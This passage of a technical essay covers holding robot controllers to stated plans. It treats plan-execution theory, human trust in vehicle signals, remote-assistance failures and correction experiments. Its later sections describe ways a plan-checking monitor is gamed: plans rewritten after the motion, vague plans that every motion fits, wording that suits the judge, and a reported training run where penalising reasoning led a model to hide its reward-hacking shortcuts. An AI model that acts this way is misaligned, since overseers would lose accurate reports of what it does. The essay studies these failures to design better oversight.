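If the drawer is already open, the arm skips the first step. If the knife slips back onto the worktop, K₂ holds again and the arm picks the knife back up. But if someone shuts the drawer while the arm is holding the knife, no kernel holds, because the arm needs an empty gripper to open the drawer. PLANEX1 would then call STRIPS to find a way back to any kernel. Putting the knife down would restore K₁, and the original plan could continue.

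Fikes describes how a similar case would be expected to go, rather than a recorded run. Shakey has to push three boxes together using a faulty map. It retries after bumping into a box that isn't on the map, and skips a push when it finds two boxes already touching. It needs a new plan only when it finds a door closed.

A gate can follow the same principle and let the robot skip or repeat steps without amending the plan. However, a kernel contains only the facts the planner used. None of the kernels in the table requires the drawer to be free of hands, so PLANEX1 would keep lowering the knife. The designer has to add that condition to the step or the shield.

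### Reasons for giving up a plan

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) argues that a major purpose of plans is to limit how much further reasoning an agent has to do. A plan can't do this if the agent reopens every decision. According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman holds that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

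Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the definition. An agent committed to a goal p for a reason q keeps the goal until it believes

p ∨ □¬p ∨ ¬q

which means that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds. For the arm, p is "the knife is in the drawer" and q could be "the user wants the worktop cleared". The arm may give up the goal once the knife is in the drawer, if the drawer is jammed for good, or if the user cancels the request. It may not do so because the controller has proposed a motion towards the dining table.

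The definition needs some changes before a gate can use it. When the child reaches into the drawer, none of the three conditions applies, since the knife could still go in and the user still wants a clear worktop. Levesque and colleagues note that a better version would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one, and a robot needs that exception from the start. The conditions also depend on what the agent believes, so a model that wrongly concluded that the drawer was jammed could abandon its plan. The gate should therefore require a sensor reading as evidence. It should also take q, the reason for the goal, from the user's instruction, because a model that could supply its own reason could also withdraw it.

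Levesque and colleagues also explain why an agent should announce that it has given up a goal. In their example, one driver leads another home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to give up the goal, but his private intention doesn't stop him from speeding off. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now recognises the road and drive on. Their definition of joint commitment therefore requires anyone who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible to let the others know.

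The same misunderstanding could happen in a kitchen. If the arm silently stops above the drawer, the person making tea may think it has finished and reach in for a spoon. Levesque and colleagues assume that the partners can always communicate. If they can't, the commitment could end at an agreed time.

### How often to reconsider

The rules above define when a plan may end, but not how often the robot should check whether those conditions are met. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for testing such policies. In it, an agent moves tiles across a grid to fill holes while objects appear and disappear.

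In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score points by reaching holes before they disappear, to compare bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured the share of available points each agent scored as they varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning was slow, while cautious agents did better when the world changed fast and planning was quick. Bold agents improved if they also reconsidered when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

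Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, with 14 levels of commitment, 11 rates of change and 51 runs of each combination. The agents ignored options that conflicted with their current plan, unless an option was important enough to trigger a predefined override. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, but the difference was not significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

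As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank. Pollack explains that in a slow world the agent has time to consider every option, so ignoring some saves little. As change speeds up, deliberating hurts the agent more, but so does missing an opportunity when it can complete only a few tasks. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change at which the cautious agent did better, but did not vary how long planning took.

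These results support holding a robot to its plan when the alternative is only slightly better. They don't apply to hazards, which the override should handle, because an agent that misses a hole loses only a few points, but a robot arm that fails to respond to a hand may cut it. The experiments also don't account for the effect of changing plans on people who may be relying on the old one, which matters in a kitchen.

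### Leaving room for interpretation

PLANEX1 treated a plan as a program to execute. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, argue that using a plan is more like following spoken directions. They gave three people one sentence of directions to a subway station three blocks away. The directions didn't mention a detour around a fence, and one street they named had no sign nearby, but all three people found the station.

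Agre and Chapman also filmed pairs of people playing arcade games. When one player said "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn immediately. Some waited for a doorway, some turned right first to kill a monster, and one went past the turn to collect an energy pod and then came back. Observers generally agreed that the players had followed the instruction.

A gate that required a left turn within a second would have blocked all of these moves. A formula with a longer time limit, such as F[0, 30](turned left), would allow them. But Agre and Chapman also describe players who turned right because there was no left turn and the speaker had obviously mixed up the words. Two people looking at the same screen can rely on each other to recognise such a slip. A gate that accepted the opposite of the plan for similar reasons would enforce very little.

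A workable compromise is to let the controller decide how and when to carry out a step, within a time limit, but require a written amendment before it changes the object, the destination or the manoeuvre. For example, if the plan is to put a knife in a drawer, the arm may go around a teapot on the way, but the plan must be amended before the arm takes the knife to the dining table instead.

### When the text is older than the motion

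A plan can also go out of date because the model generates text more slowly than motion. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the type of robot model that Zawalski and colleagues introduced, which generates a long text before every movement. In 1,110 recorded episodes, only 8.4% of the high-level plan in this text changed from one step to the next, on average.

Fast ECoT stores the text from the previous step and generates all parts of the new text in parallel, using the stored version as context. An asynchronous variant outputs each movement as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the new text, and updates the stored text in the background.

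| Version | Time per step, simulation | Success, simulation | Time per step, real arm | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 s | 70% | 5.6 s | 64% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.2 s | 80% | 2.5 s | 63% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.7 s | 78% | 0.7 s | 70% |

The delay did little harm on average, but success in simulated tasks with varied object layouts fell from 83% to 75% when the text updated asynchronously. Duan and colleagues suggest the text about object positions was out of date. If the slowest part of the text still takes about 2.2 seconds, the arm makes around three movements before that part catches up with the images.

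Duan and colleagues also cut the text short at various points, made the model output a movement, and measured how much that movement differed from the one it output after the full text. The difference was generally smaller for the asynchronous variant, so the later text had less influence on its movements. That may be sensible if the text is old and the image is new, but it gives a designer less reason to trust that the arm will follow its plan.

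The parts of the stored text also update separately, so a movement may depend on a new subtask and an old description of the scene. A gate for such a robot should number each version of each part and record which versions each movement used. It can then check whether the movement fits the text it was based on and whether that text still applies. If the gate compared the movement only with the newest text, it could not distinguish a controller that followed an outdated plan from one that did not follow its plan.

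### Going back to an earlier step

In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) have the robot reconsider near the end of each subtask, where they say failures often occur. They trained a VLA to output its progress through the current subtask along with each movement. When progress reaches 0.9, a vision-language model, GPT-5.2, uses the list of subtasks and images from two cameras to decide whether the robot should continue or go back to the earliest subtask that would restore what is missing. For example, if the arm has dropped an object, the robot has to return to the grasping subtask.

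The arm goes back by reversing its recorded movements. The objects stay where they are, so the VLA has to locate them again. It then generates eight candidate motions and carries out the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

In simulation, these corrections raised the success rate of one VLA from 89.3% to 95.3%. On a real arm, successes rose from 36 to 41 out of 45 trials, which could be due to chance. The researchers also sabotaged subtasks just before the check, for instance by swapping a grape for an aubergine under the open gripper. The arm recovered in about 80% of these trials.

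GPT-5.2 predicted failure too often. When Ma and colleagues ended every simulated attempt at the first predicted failure, success fell to 79.7%, so about one attempt in ten would have succeeded despite the prediction. These false alarms do little harm if the robot only repeats a subtask, but they would be a poor basis for abandoning the plan.

A designer can use this method without amending the plan, because the robot only moves back through a list it has already stated. The gate should be stricter than CycleVLA when a subtask runs out of retries. CycleVLA then finishes the subtask and moves on, even if GPT-5.2 still predicts failure, but a robot with a binding plan should stop and request a new one. Going back also works only if the earlier movements are reversible. An arm can't undo pouring tea, and someone may now be standing in a path that was clear ten seconds ago, so the shield has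 to check the return path too.

### A protocol for the arm with the knife

The following rules combine these ideas for the kitchen arm. They are a starting point for testing, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Event | Is a new plan allowed? | What the arm does in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A step is complete | Not needed | Starts the next step |
| The knife slips back onto the worktop | Not needed for the first two retries | Picks the knife up again |
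| A sensor confirms that the drawer is shut or blocked | Yes, immediately | Holds the knife still |
| A hand enters the drawer | Yes, immediately | Stops and backs away under the shield's control |
| The user cancels the task | Yes, immediately | Holds the knife still |
| A better place for the knife becomes available | Yes, but only after the current step | Continues |
| The gate rejects a motion | No, unless another event in this table has occurred | Requests another motion |

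The last rule stops the model from getting a rejected motion approved by rewriting the plan. If the rejections continue, the system switches to the fallback controller.

The arm should be able to brake, hold still or back away at any time without waiting for a plan, as long as the shield allows it. Permission to open the gripper must depend on what it is holding, because opening it is right if it has trapped a finger but wrong if it is holding a knife above someone's foot. The gate should also limit how far the arm may back away, say to 20 centimetres. Otherwise, a series of retreats could carry the knife to the dining table without a plan.

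The change itself takes four steps:

1. The gate suspends the old plan, deletes any movements still waiting to be carried out, and records the event and the sensor reading.
2. The model generates a new plan, and a separate program checks it against the safety rules.
3. The robot tells everyone who may be relying on the old plan, including people nearby, the supervisor and any other robots involved. The message names the event and both plans: "Drawer blocked. I was putting the knife away. I will now put it on the magnetic rack." Some changes may also need a person's approval.
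4. The gate gives the new plan a number and a start time. From then on, it accepts only motions that the controller generated after that time, using that plan.

Each plan also needs an expiry time, which depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change. A hand half a metre from the drawer, moving at one metre per second, gets there in half a second. Text that takes 2.2 seconds to update is too slow to keep the knife away from that hand, so a fast sensor and the shield have to do it. The plan can cover facts that change more slowly, such as which knife to move and which drawer is free, and might stay valid for ten seconds. The robot can then renew it by rechecking those facts. If it can't confirm them, it holds still. In a moving car, an expired plan would have to trigger a fallback manoeuvre instead.

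### Detecting a plan rewritten to fit the motion

The gate should keep the log itself, in a form that the model can't edit. Suppose it contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Plan 7 starts: put the knife in the drawer |
| 0.4 s | Motion A, based on plan 7, heads for the dining table. Blocked |
| 0.9 s | Model requests plan 8: put the knife on the dining table. Stated reason: drawer blocked |
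| 0.9 s | Drawer sensor: open and clear |
| 1.1 s | Motion B, based on plan 8, stays within 2 cm of motion A |

The model seems to have rewritten the plan to fit motion A. The motion came before the plan that would justify it, the sensor reading contradicts the stated reason, and the new motion is nearly the same as the blocked one. Under the protocol, the gate would have rejected plan 8 at 0.9 seconds. In a system without that rule, someone could find the problem only afterwards, by reading the log.

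The order of events alone doesn't prove that the model rewrote its plan in this way. If the drawer was blocked, the controller may have responded to the camera images before the model updated its written plan, which takes longer, and the same entries would describe a sensible correction. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by blocking the drawer and measuring what share of the new plans fit the motion the gate had just rejected. If the share is much higher when nothing has blocked the drawer, the model is probably changing its plans to fit its motions.

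Engineers can also run an editing test on the scene, giving the controller plan 7 again instead of plan 8 to see whether the new text changed the motion. They should run this test on some uneventful tasks too, because if a model's first plan describes a motion it would have made anyway, the log will show no blocked motion.

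## What a binding plan gives the human supervisor

A supervisor can use a robot's stated plan to foresee, approve or correct what the robot will do, or to reconstruct events after an accident. Foresight and approval are of little use unless the motion matches the plan, so a gate can help with both. Correction depends on the coupling between plan and motion, which a gate doesn't change. Reconstruction depends mostly on what the system records.

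### Foreseeing what the robot will do

People who can see a robot's plan may rely on it instead of watching the robot. Researchers have measured this by putting pedestrians in front of simulated cars that display one intention and carry out another. The cars use lights or symbols rather than sentences, but a gate is meant to prevent the same mismatch between displayed plan and action.

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people walk around a room-sized simulator and decide 50 times whether to cross in front of an automated car. The researchers explained beforehand that a band of white light on the car meant it was yielding. A car without the light might or might not stop. After 18 correct signals, the light came on but the car kept driving at 48 km/h.

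The analysis left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Of the other 53 people, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, and it hit some of them. In the 636 earlier trials in which the car drove on without showing the light, this had happened only four times.

The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, 2.8 seconds before it reached the pedestrian. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 15 metres to stop, so a gate would have had to trigger the brakes within 1.7 seconds. The fast decision model that Yu and colleagues tested could do that, but the DeepSeek judge takes 3.75 seconds, which is too slow. It would be safer to turn the light on only after the gate has approved a trajectory that stops. The gate would then have to hold the car to that trajectory, because Zhang and colleagues found that a car's actual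 motion often contradicts its decision even when its planned trajectory matched it.

In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied a failure that a gate could easily miss. Thirty people in virtual reality crossed a road in front of a car that was slowing down. In 72 of each person's 90 trials, the car stopped for them. In the other 18, it was only slowing to join a queue at a traffic light further on. The car flashed its headlights, showed a pulsing band of light, or gave no signal. Drivers in Britain often flash their headlights to give way, while the light band was new to the participants.

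The analysis covered 29 people. When the car was slowing for the traffic light, it hit someone 11 times in 174 trials with flashing headlights, and 3 times in 348 trials with the light band or no signal. All 14 collisions involved the same five people, and 13 happened in the first two thirds of the experiment. The others also became more cautious with practice.

In these trials the car was slowing down, so a gate comparing its trajectory with the plan "slow down" would have approved it. But the pedestrians were wrong about whom the car was slowing for. A plan that outsiders can see should state where the car will stop, and the gate should check that position.

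*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports a smaller experiment in which nine people saw a car with a false display in the ninth of twelve trials. All nine waited, but in about half of these cases the car displayed a "wait" symbol and then stopped, so only four or five people saw a "walk" symbol on a car that drove on. If each of them had a 36% chance of stepping out, there would still be an 11 to 17% chance that none did, so the two results don't contradict each other.

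Most people watch the car as well as its display. Participants in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) rated a car's yielding, speed and distance as more important to their decisions than anything it displayed. Whether they crossed depended mainly on whether the car yielded, and changing its exterior made little difference. In the experiment with the false light, nearly two thirds of the participants stayed off the road or got back in time, but a designer still can't accept a display that misleads the rest.

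### Trust that enforcement could earn

These results support the serious objection that readable plans encourage people to trust a robot more than it has earned. Participants in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment trusted the car more and crossed earlier when it showed the light. A sentence that gives a reason, such as "stopping because a pedestrian is waiting", may be even more persuasive, though none of these experiments tested that.

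Bad experiences correct this trust only partly. After the false signal, average trust fell to about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, but it recovered almost completely in the next trial. Holländer and colleagues saw the same rapid recovery. In their study, seven of the nine people who had seen the false display said afterwards that the car had behaved as expected.

In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car approaching in a car park. The car's light signal sometimes contradicted its motion. Ratings of the signal fell after repeated malfunctions, but people aged 65 or over rated it more highly than younger people throughout. Older people are also more likely to be severely injured in an accident.

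One reply to the objection is that a gate makes some of this trust deserved. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, 26 of 100 trajectories did not match their plans. A gate using their most accurate monitor would have passed 75 trajectories, including 5 that did not match. A supervisor who relied on the plans of the trajectories that passed would be wrong about 7% of the time, instead of 26% without the gate.

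People may check less when there are fewer mismatches, so fewer mismatches don't automatically make them safer. If these rates applied, purely for illustration, to signals that a car will stop, 26% of the signals would be false without a gate, and pedestrians would soon become wary. When Kaleefathullah and colleagues showed their participants a second false signal, 5 of the 53 (9%) were on the road as the car passed. If 9% of people acted on false signals, about 2.4% of all signals would bring someone into the car's path. With a gate, only 7% of signals would be false, but if reliance went back up to 36%, the result would again be about 2.4%, so the gate would have made crossing more convenient but no safer.

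Evidence supports only some parts of the reply. Experiments show that people cross sooner when correct signals accompany a car's motion. Yu and colleagues found that a monitor can detect most mismatches, though only in recorded simulations. There is some evidence that people adjust to a display's reliability, but unevenly. All five people who were on the road at the second false signal came from the group whose light usually came on one second after the car had started braking. Nobody made the mistake twice in the other group, whose light usually came on one second before braking. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that this group had learned to wait for visible braking.

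None of these studies tested people with a plan that a gate enforced, so the results don't show whether people would understand what enforcement covers. Someone who learns that a robot's plan is binding could easily conclude that the plan is safe, but a consistency check doesn't establish safety. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiments with a gate that blocks most mismatches, tell half of the participants about it, and count how many in each half act on the false signals that remain.

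### Approving a plan before the robot acts

If nothing holds the controller to the plan, a supervisor can approve "put the knife in the drawer" and the arm can still carry the knife to the dining table. When a gate holds the controller to the plan, the approval covers every motion that carries out the plan, including dangerous ones, so the approval screen should show the limits on speed and distance as well as the plan.

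A human supervisor can't approve every plan. If a robot produces ten plans a second and the supervisor needs two seconds to read and answer each one, the supervisor falls another 19 plans behind with every answer. Asking for approval makes sense only if the robot can wait safely and the facts behind the plan will still hold when the answer arrives.

| Plan | Can it wait for a person? | What the robot does in the meantime |
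|---|---|---|
| Pick up a knife from the worktop | Yes | Stands still with an empty gripper |
| Put a knife it is holding in a new place | Yes, for a short time | Holds the knife still, away from people |
| Cross a solid line to pass a blocked lane | Yes, if the car has stopped in a safe place | Stays there |
| Change lanes on a motorway | Rarely, because the gap may close within seconds | Keeps its lane |
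| Brake for a pedestrian | No | Brakes |

German law already gives a person this kind of role. The Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz) defines a driverless car's technical supervisor as the person who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the car must enter a minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that the supervisor need not watch constantly, but the system must alert them when it needs a decision. The car therefore handles ordinary driving itself and needs human approval only for exceptions.

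Even if robots ask for help only in exceptional cases, their requests can overwhelm the people who answer them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

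Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

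The number of people needed is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If an answer takes half a minute, one request a minute keeps one person busy half the time, but 60 a minute keep 30 people busy. A company that planned for the average would have too few people on a day when the same event made every car send a request. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

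A person can also give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driverless Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The car sent remote staff the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

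A gate would not have helped, because driving on was consistent with the plan that followed from the answer. The agent's wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, a far more serious mistake than a wrong "Yes", which would only have made the car wait a little longer. When an answer would release a robot from a safety limit, the designer could require a second person to agree, or have the robot wait until its own sensors show that the hazard has gone.

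### Correcting a plan that is wrong

In an early test of correction in 2024, Zawalski and colleagues chose three difficult kinds of task on which their robot arm succeeded only 32% of the time. They let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!" ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to include the remark, and the robot kept the corrected text for five steps before generating its own again. With these corrections, the arm succeeded 80% of the time.

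Two robot models that don't generate reasoning received the same kind of help through their instructions and improved less, which suggests that the reasoning text was a useful place to put the correction. But the person was watching a single robot and could see what was going wrong, so the result doesn't show how well one supervisor could correct many robots. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the corrected text contradicts other text the model receives.

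*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* presents that test, using DeepThinkVLA on the ten simulated tasks of LIBERO-Goal. All ten share a scene, with the same stove, bowl, wine bottle and other objects, so the images don't show which task the arm should do. The model generates a new reasoning text every ten steps and computes the next ten movements from the images, the instruction and this text.

The researchers used a program that replaces each object name in a text with another, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, the reasoning, both or neither. Each condition had 600 attempts, 60 per task.

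| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success | Loss compared with correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Generated from the correct instruction | 97.3% | – |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% | 20.8 points |
| Object names swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5% | 85.8 points |
| Object names swapped | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% | 38.0 points |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction. Success improved on all ten tasks, which would be very unlikely by chance. The gains varied widely. Success rose from 3% to 90% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

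Before the test, the researchers predicted that correct reasoning would leave a loss of only 5 to 15 points, but the actual loss was 38.0. They can't tell how much of it came from the wrong instruction and how much from the conflict between the two texts. The way they inserted the reasoning may also have had an effect. They checked this at only one moment of one task, where reinserting the model's own text changed the first movement slightly.

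If the instruction names the wrong object, the supervisor should correct it as well as the plan, because otherwise it conflicts with the corrected plan every time the model computes a motion. If only the plan is wrong, correcting it removes the conflict. The 20.8-point loss shows that approving the instruction is not enough, because the reasoning can still direct the arm to the wrong object. In five recorded attempts to turn on the stove with swapped reasoning, the arm failed twice. Both times the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm moved toward it. In the three successful attempts, the reasoning named objects that weren't in the scene.

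The experiment probably overstates what a person could achieve by editing the plan alone. The model generated the correct reasoning after separately receiving the correct instruction, and the researchers inserted a fresh version every ten steps. An attempt could last 300 steps, so it might need 30 corrected texts. A person could instead write one correction for the system to keep, but DeepThinkVLA's text describes the current scene as well as the next movement, and that description would soon be out of date. The system should keep only the corrected goal and let the model update the rest.

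A gate holding the arm to the corrected plan could have blocked any motion towards the wrong object in the 41% of attempts that failed despite correct reasoning, though neither experiment tested this. The arm would still have failed the task, but it might have stopped instead of picking up a knife when the supervisor had told it to pick up a spoon.

Other mistakes lie outside the plan. If an arm has the right goal but pushes a box slightly too far left, rewriting "push the box to the wall" doesn't help. *RoboThink* (2026), which uses an AI agent as the supervisor, handles the two kinds of mistake differently. When the goal is wrong, the agent rewrites the instruction, and the robot undoes its motion before starting again. When the execution is wrong, the agent sends feedback such as "push right, slightly" directly to the part of the model that computes the motion, which the researchers trained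 to follow such feedback. The approach worked with three robot models in three simulators. A designer who adds a feedback channel to a robot with a binding plan should have the gate check the adjusted motion too, or a series of small pushes could carry the object somewhere the plan doesn't allow.

All of this requires a controller that responds to the meaning of its text. If an editing test shows that it doesn't, the supervisor should stop the robot instead of editing its plan.

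### Reconstructing what happened

After an accident, a gate's record shows investigators that the gate compared a particular motion with a particular plan and passed or blocked it. This holds even if the coupling between plan and action is weak, in which case it would be a mistake to read the robot's last plan as its reason for acting.

With a record of the plan, the proposed motion, the gate's decision and the actual motion, investigators could tell apart the four ways in which a robot with a gate can cause harm:

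| Cause of the harm | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| The plan permitted it | The gate passed the motion, a later review agrees that it fitted the plan, and the robot carried it out as predicted |
| The check made an error | The gate passed the motion, but a later review finds that it did not fit the plan |
| The execution departed from the prediction | The gate passed the motion, but the sensors recorded a different one |
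| The response to an alarm caused it | The gate had blocked a motion, and the robot was stopping or under the fallback controller |

Current rules don't require all of this information. According to the Library of Congress, the data that the keeper of a driverless car in Germany must store include the car's position, speed and acceleration, the times when someone authorised an alternative manoeuvre, and the commands sent to the car from outside. The keeper doesn't have to store a stated plan or the motions that the system considered and rejected. Investigators could therefore tell that a car accelerated after a supervisor's approval, but not whether the supervisor had approved that acceleration.

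The school bus case shows why it can be useful to record a car's exchange with a person. Video alone would show a car that stopped correctly and then drove on for no apparent reason. The question and answer show that a person told the car the bus had no active signals. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it would need more than the word "No" to do so. The remedy is a better picture if the person's screen didn't show the stop arms, but it may be better training or more time to answer if it did. The record of an approval should therefore include the images and the plan that the person saw, how long they had to decide, and exactly what they agreed to.

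## How the check can be gamed

Gaming a plan check means getting more motions past it without making the robot follow its plans any better. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever outputs score well and selection keeps whatever passes. Either can produce a robot that raises few alarms but moves as it did before. Wu and colleagues use this kind of selection to choose among candidate motions.

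A model behaves strategically if it words its plans to pass the check because passing helps it reach some goal. An outsider can also tamper with the text of a plan. A better reward can correct the effects of training but doesn't prevent tampering, so a designer has to consider each cause separately.

A robot arm that waters houseplants gives harmless examples of the main routes.

| Route | Example | Countermeasure |
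|---|---|---|
| A plan so vague that every motion fits | "Look after the plants" | Minimum content for plans |
| A true plan that omits a side effect | "Water the fern", with a path that drips on a newspaper | Forbidden side effects |
| A plan written after the motion was chosen | The arm turns to the cactus, then the model writes "water the cactus" | Time-stamped plans |
| Wording that suits the judge | The judge gives higher scores to plans containing "gently" | A separately trained judge |
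| Text altered between writing and use | "Water the fern if its soil is dry" loses its last five words | Protected text |

Training or strategic behaviour can lead to any of these except altered text, which takes an outsider or a software fault.

### How a penalty can teach a model to say less

Suppose a plan states k conditions that the gate can check, such as which plant to water and how much water to pour. If the motion breaks each condition independently with probability p, the chance of at least one mismatch is

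1 − (1 − p)^k

If a plan states four conditions and the arm violates each one independently 10% of the time, its motion contradicts the plan 34% of the time. Improving the controller until each violation rate is 5% lowers that figure to 19%. Leaving three of the four conditions out of the plan lowers it to 10%, even though the arm moves exactly as before. A training penalty for mismatches therefore rewards shortening the plan more than improving the motion. The shorter plan is probably also easier to learn.

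*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally created a similar incentive for a model that was not a robot. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task properly, but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

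*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often shortcut-related terms appeared, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts also increased by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting those terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

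In a comparable run, Google calculated the reward without using the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that pressure on the text made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2025, where a model penalised for its reasoning cheated less but still cheated, and stopped mentioning it entirely.

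Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARity*, tested something closer to a plan check on a language model that answered law and medical exam questions. When they rewarded only correct answers on the law questions, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen answer rose from 7% to 31%. They then had a second model read the reasoning and identify which options the reasoning endorsed. They penalised responses whose answer did not match those options, as well as reasoning that gave no clear verdict on the options.

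When Lin and colleagues applied this penalty from the start, the reasoning became much shorter and more superficial, even on questions that needed detailed analysis. They avoided this by first training the model on 500 questions to discuss each option separately. Average consistency then reached 91.8%, compared with 75.3% when they rewarded only correct answers. Their judge caught 94% of the contradictions that a much larger model found. A smaller judge caught 40%, and training with it again led to superficial text.

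### Rewards for agreement in driving models

Engineers already train driving models to make text and motion agree. Unlike Google's penalty, which discouraged mentioning a shortcut, these rewards require a stated decision to compare with the trajectory. Alpamayo-R1, for example, could not increase its reward by writing nothing, but it could do so by stating whichever manoeuvre was easiest to match, such as keeping its lane at a steady speed.

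Some rewards cover only part of the behaviour. Yu and colleagues describe WorkDrive, a driving model rewarded when its steering labels agree with its trajectory. This reward does not check speed. Another system they describe has a reward that compares fields in the reasoning with the model's final action label, so on its own it does not constrain the trajectory.

Foutter and colleagues rewarded agreement along the whole chain from image to motion. They trained a small vision-language model called Pinocchio to judge the five links in their consistency formula, using 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained a driving model to increase both Pinocchio's score and the accuracy of the driving model's trajectory, and compared it with models trained on other rewards. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany and for the 66 scenes with inserted hazards.

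| Training reward | Trajectory error | Description fits scene | Motion fits decision | All five links consistent | Hazard handled in both text and motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.1 m | 48% | 60% | 28% | – |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.2 m | 52% | 74% | 43% | 3 of 66 |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 4.3 m | 77% | 78% | 58% | 3 of 66 |
| Trajectory accuracy and critic | 4.3 m | 69% | 83% | 61% | 5 of 66 |

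Training on trajectory accuracy alone raised full consistency from 28% to 43%, even though that reward ignored the text. Agreement can therefore improve just because the car drives better. Adding the critic raised consistency to 61%, but Gemini also judged these results, so part of the gain may come from text that Gemini tends to rate highly. In the hazard test, the advantage over the other models was two scenes, which could easily be chance.

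Pinocchio, the critic, was least accurate at judging whether the description fitted the scene and whether the justification followed from the description. The model trained with it did worse on both links than the model trained on reference reasoning. Foutter and colleagues conclude that the critic's limitations carry over into the reward.

None of this shows a driving model learning to omit things to avoid a penalty, and there seems to be no robot experiment comparable to Google's. *Commit2Drive* does show how narrow the improvement can be, because its penalty for mismatches covered the planned trajectory and not the car's actual motion. Training can also reduce how much a driving model writes. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning only where this improves the trajectory, which cuts computing time by 14% compared with always reasoning. That reduction is intended, but if the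 same model were also penalized for mismatches, it could avoid the penalty by skipping the text.

### Telling better motion from better wording

If the mismatch rate falls after training, engineers can find out why by swapping stated plans between the old and new versions of the model. Suppose 60% of the old plans matched the old motions, and 80% of the new plans match the new motions in the same scenes. If 80% of the new plans also match the old motions, the improvement came from the wording. If instead 80% of the old plans match the new motions, the robot has become better at doing what it used to say it would do. The swap is uninformative where the new version chooses a different manoeuvre, and someone then has to judge whether the new choice is better.

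Engineers should also measure the quality of the motion without reference to the text, because consistency can improve much more than quality does. Lin and colleagues' method raised consistency by 16.5 percentage points over ordinary training, but the share of correct answers rose by only 0.2 points. Experts who graded samples of the reasoning and conclusions rated their correctness at 3.5 out of 5, up from 3.3. For a robot, the equivalent measures are collisions, completed tasks and whether the motion responds properly when engineers edit the plan or add a hazard to the scene.

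### Setting a minimum content for plans

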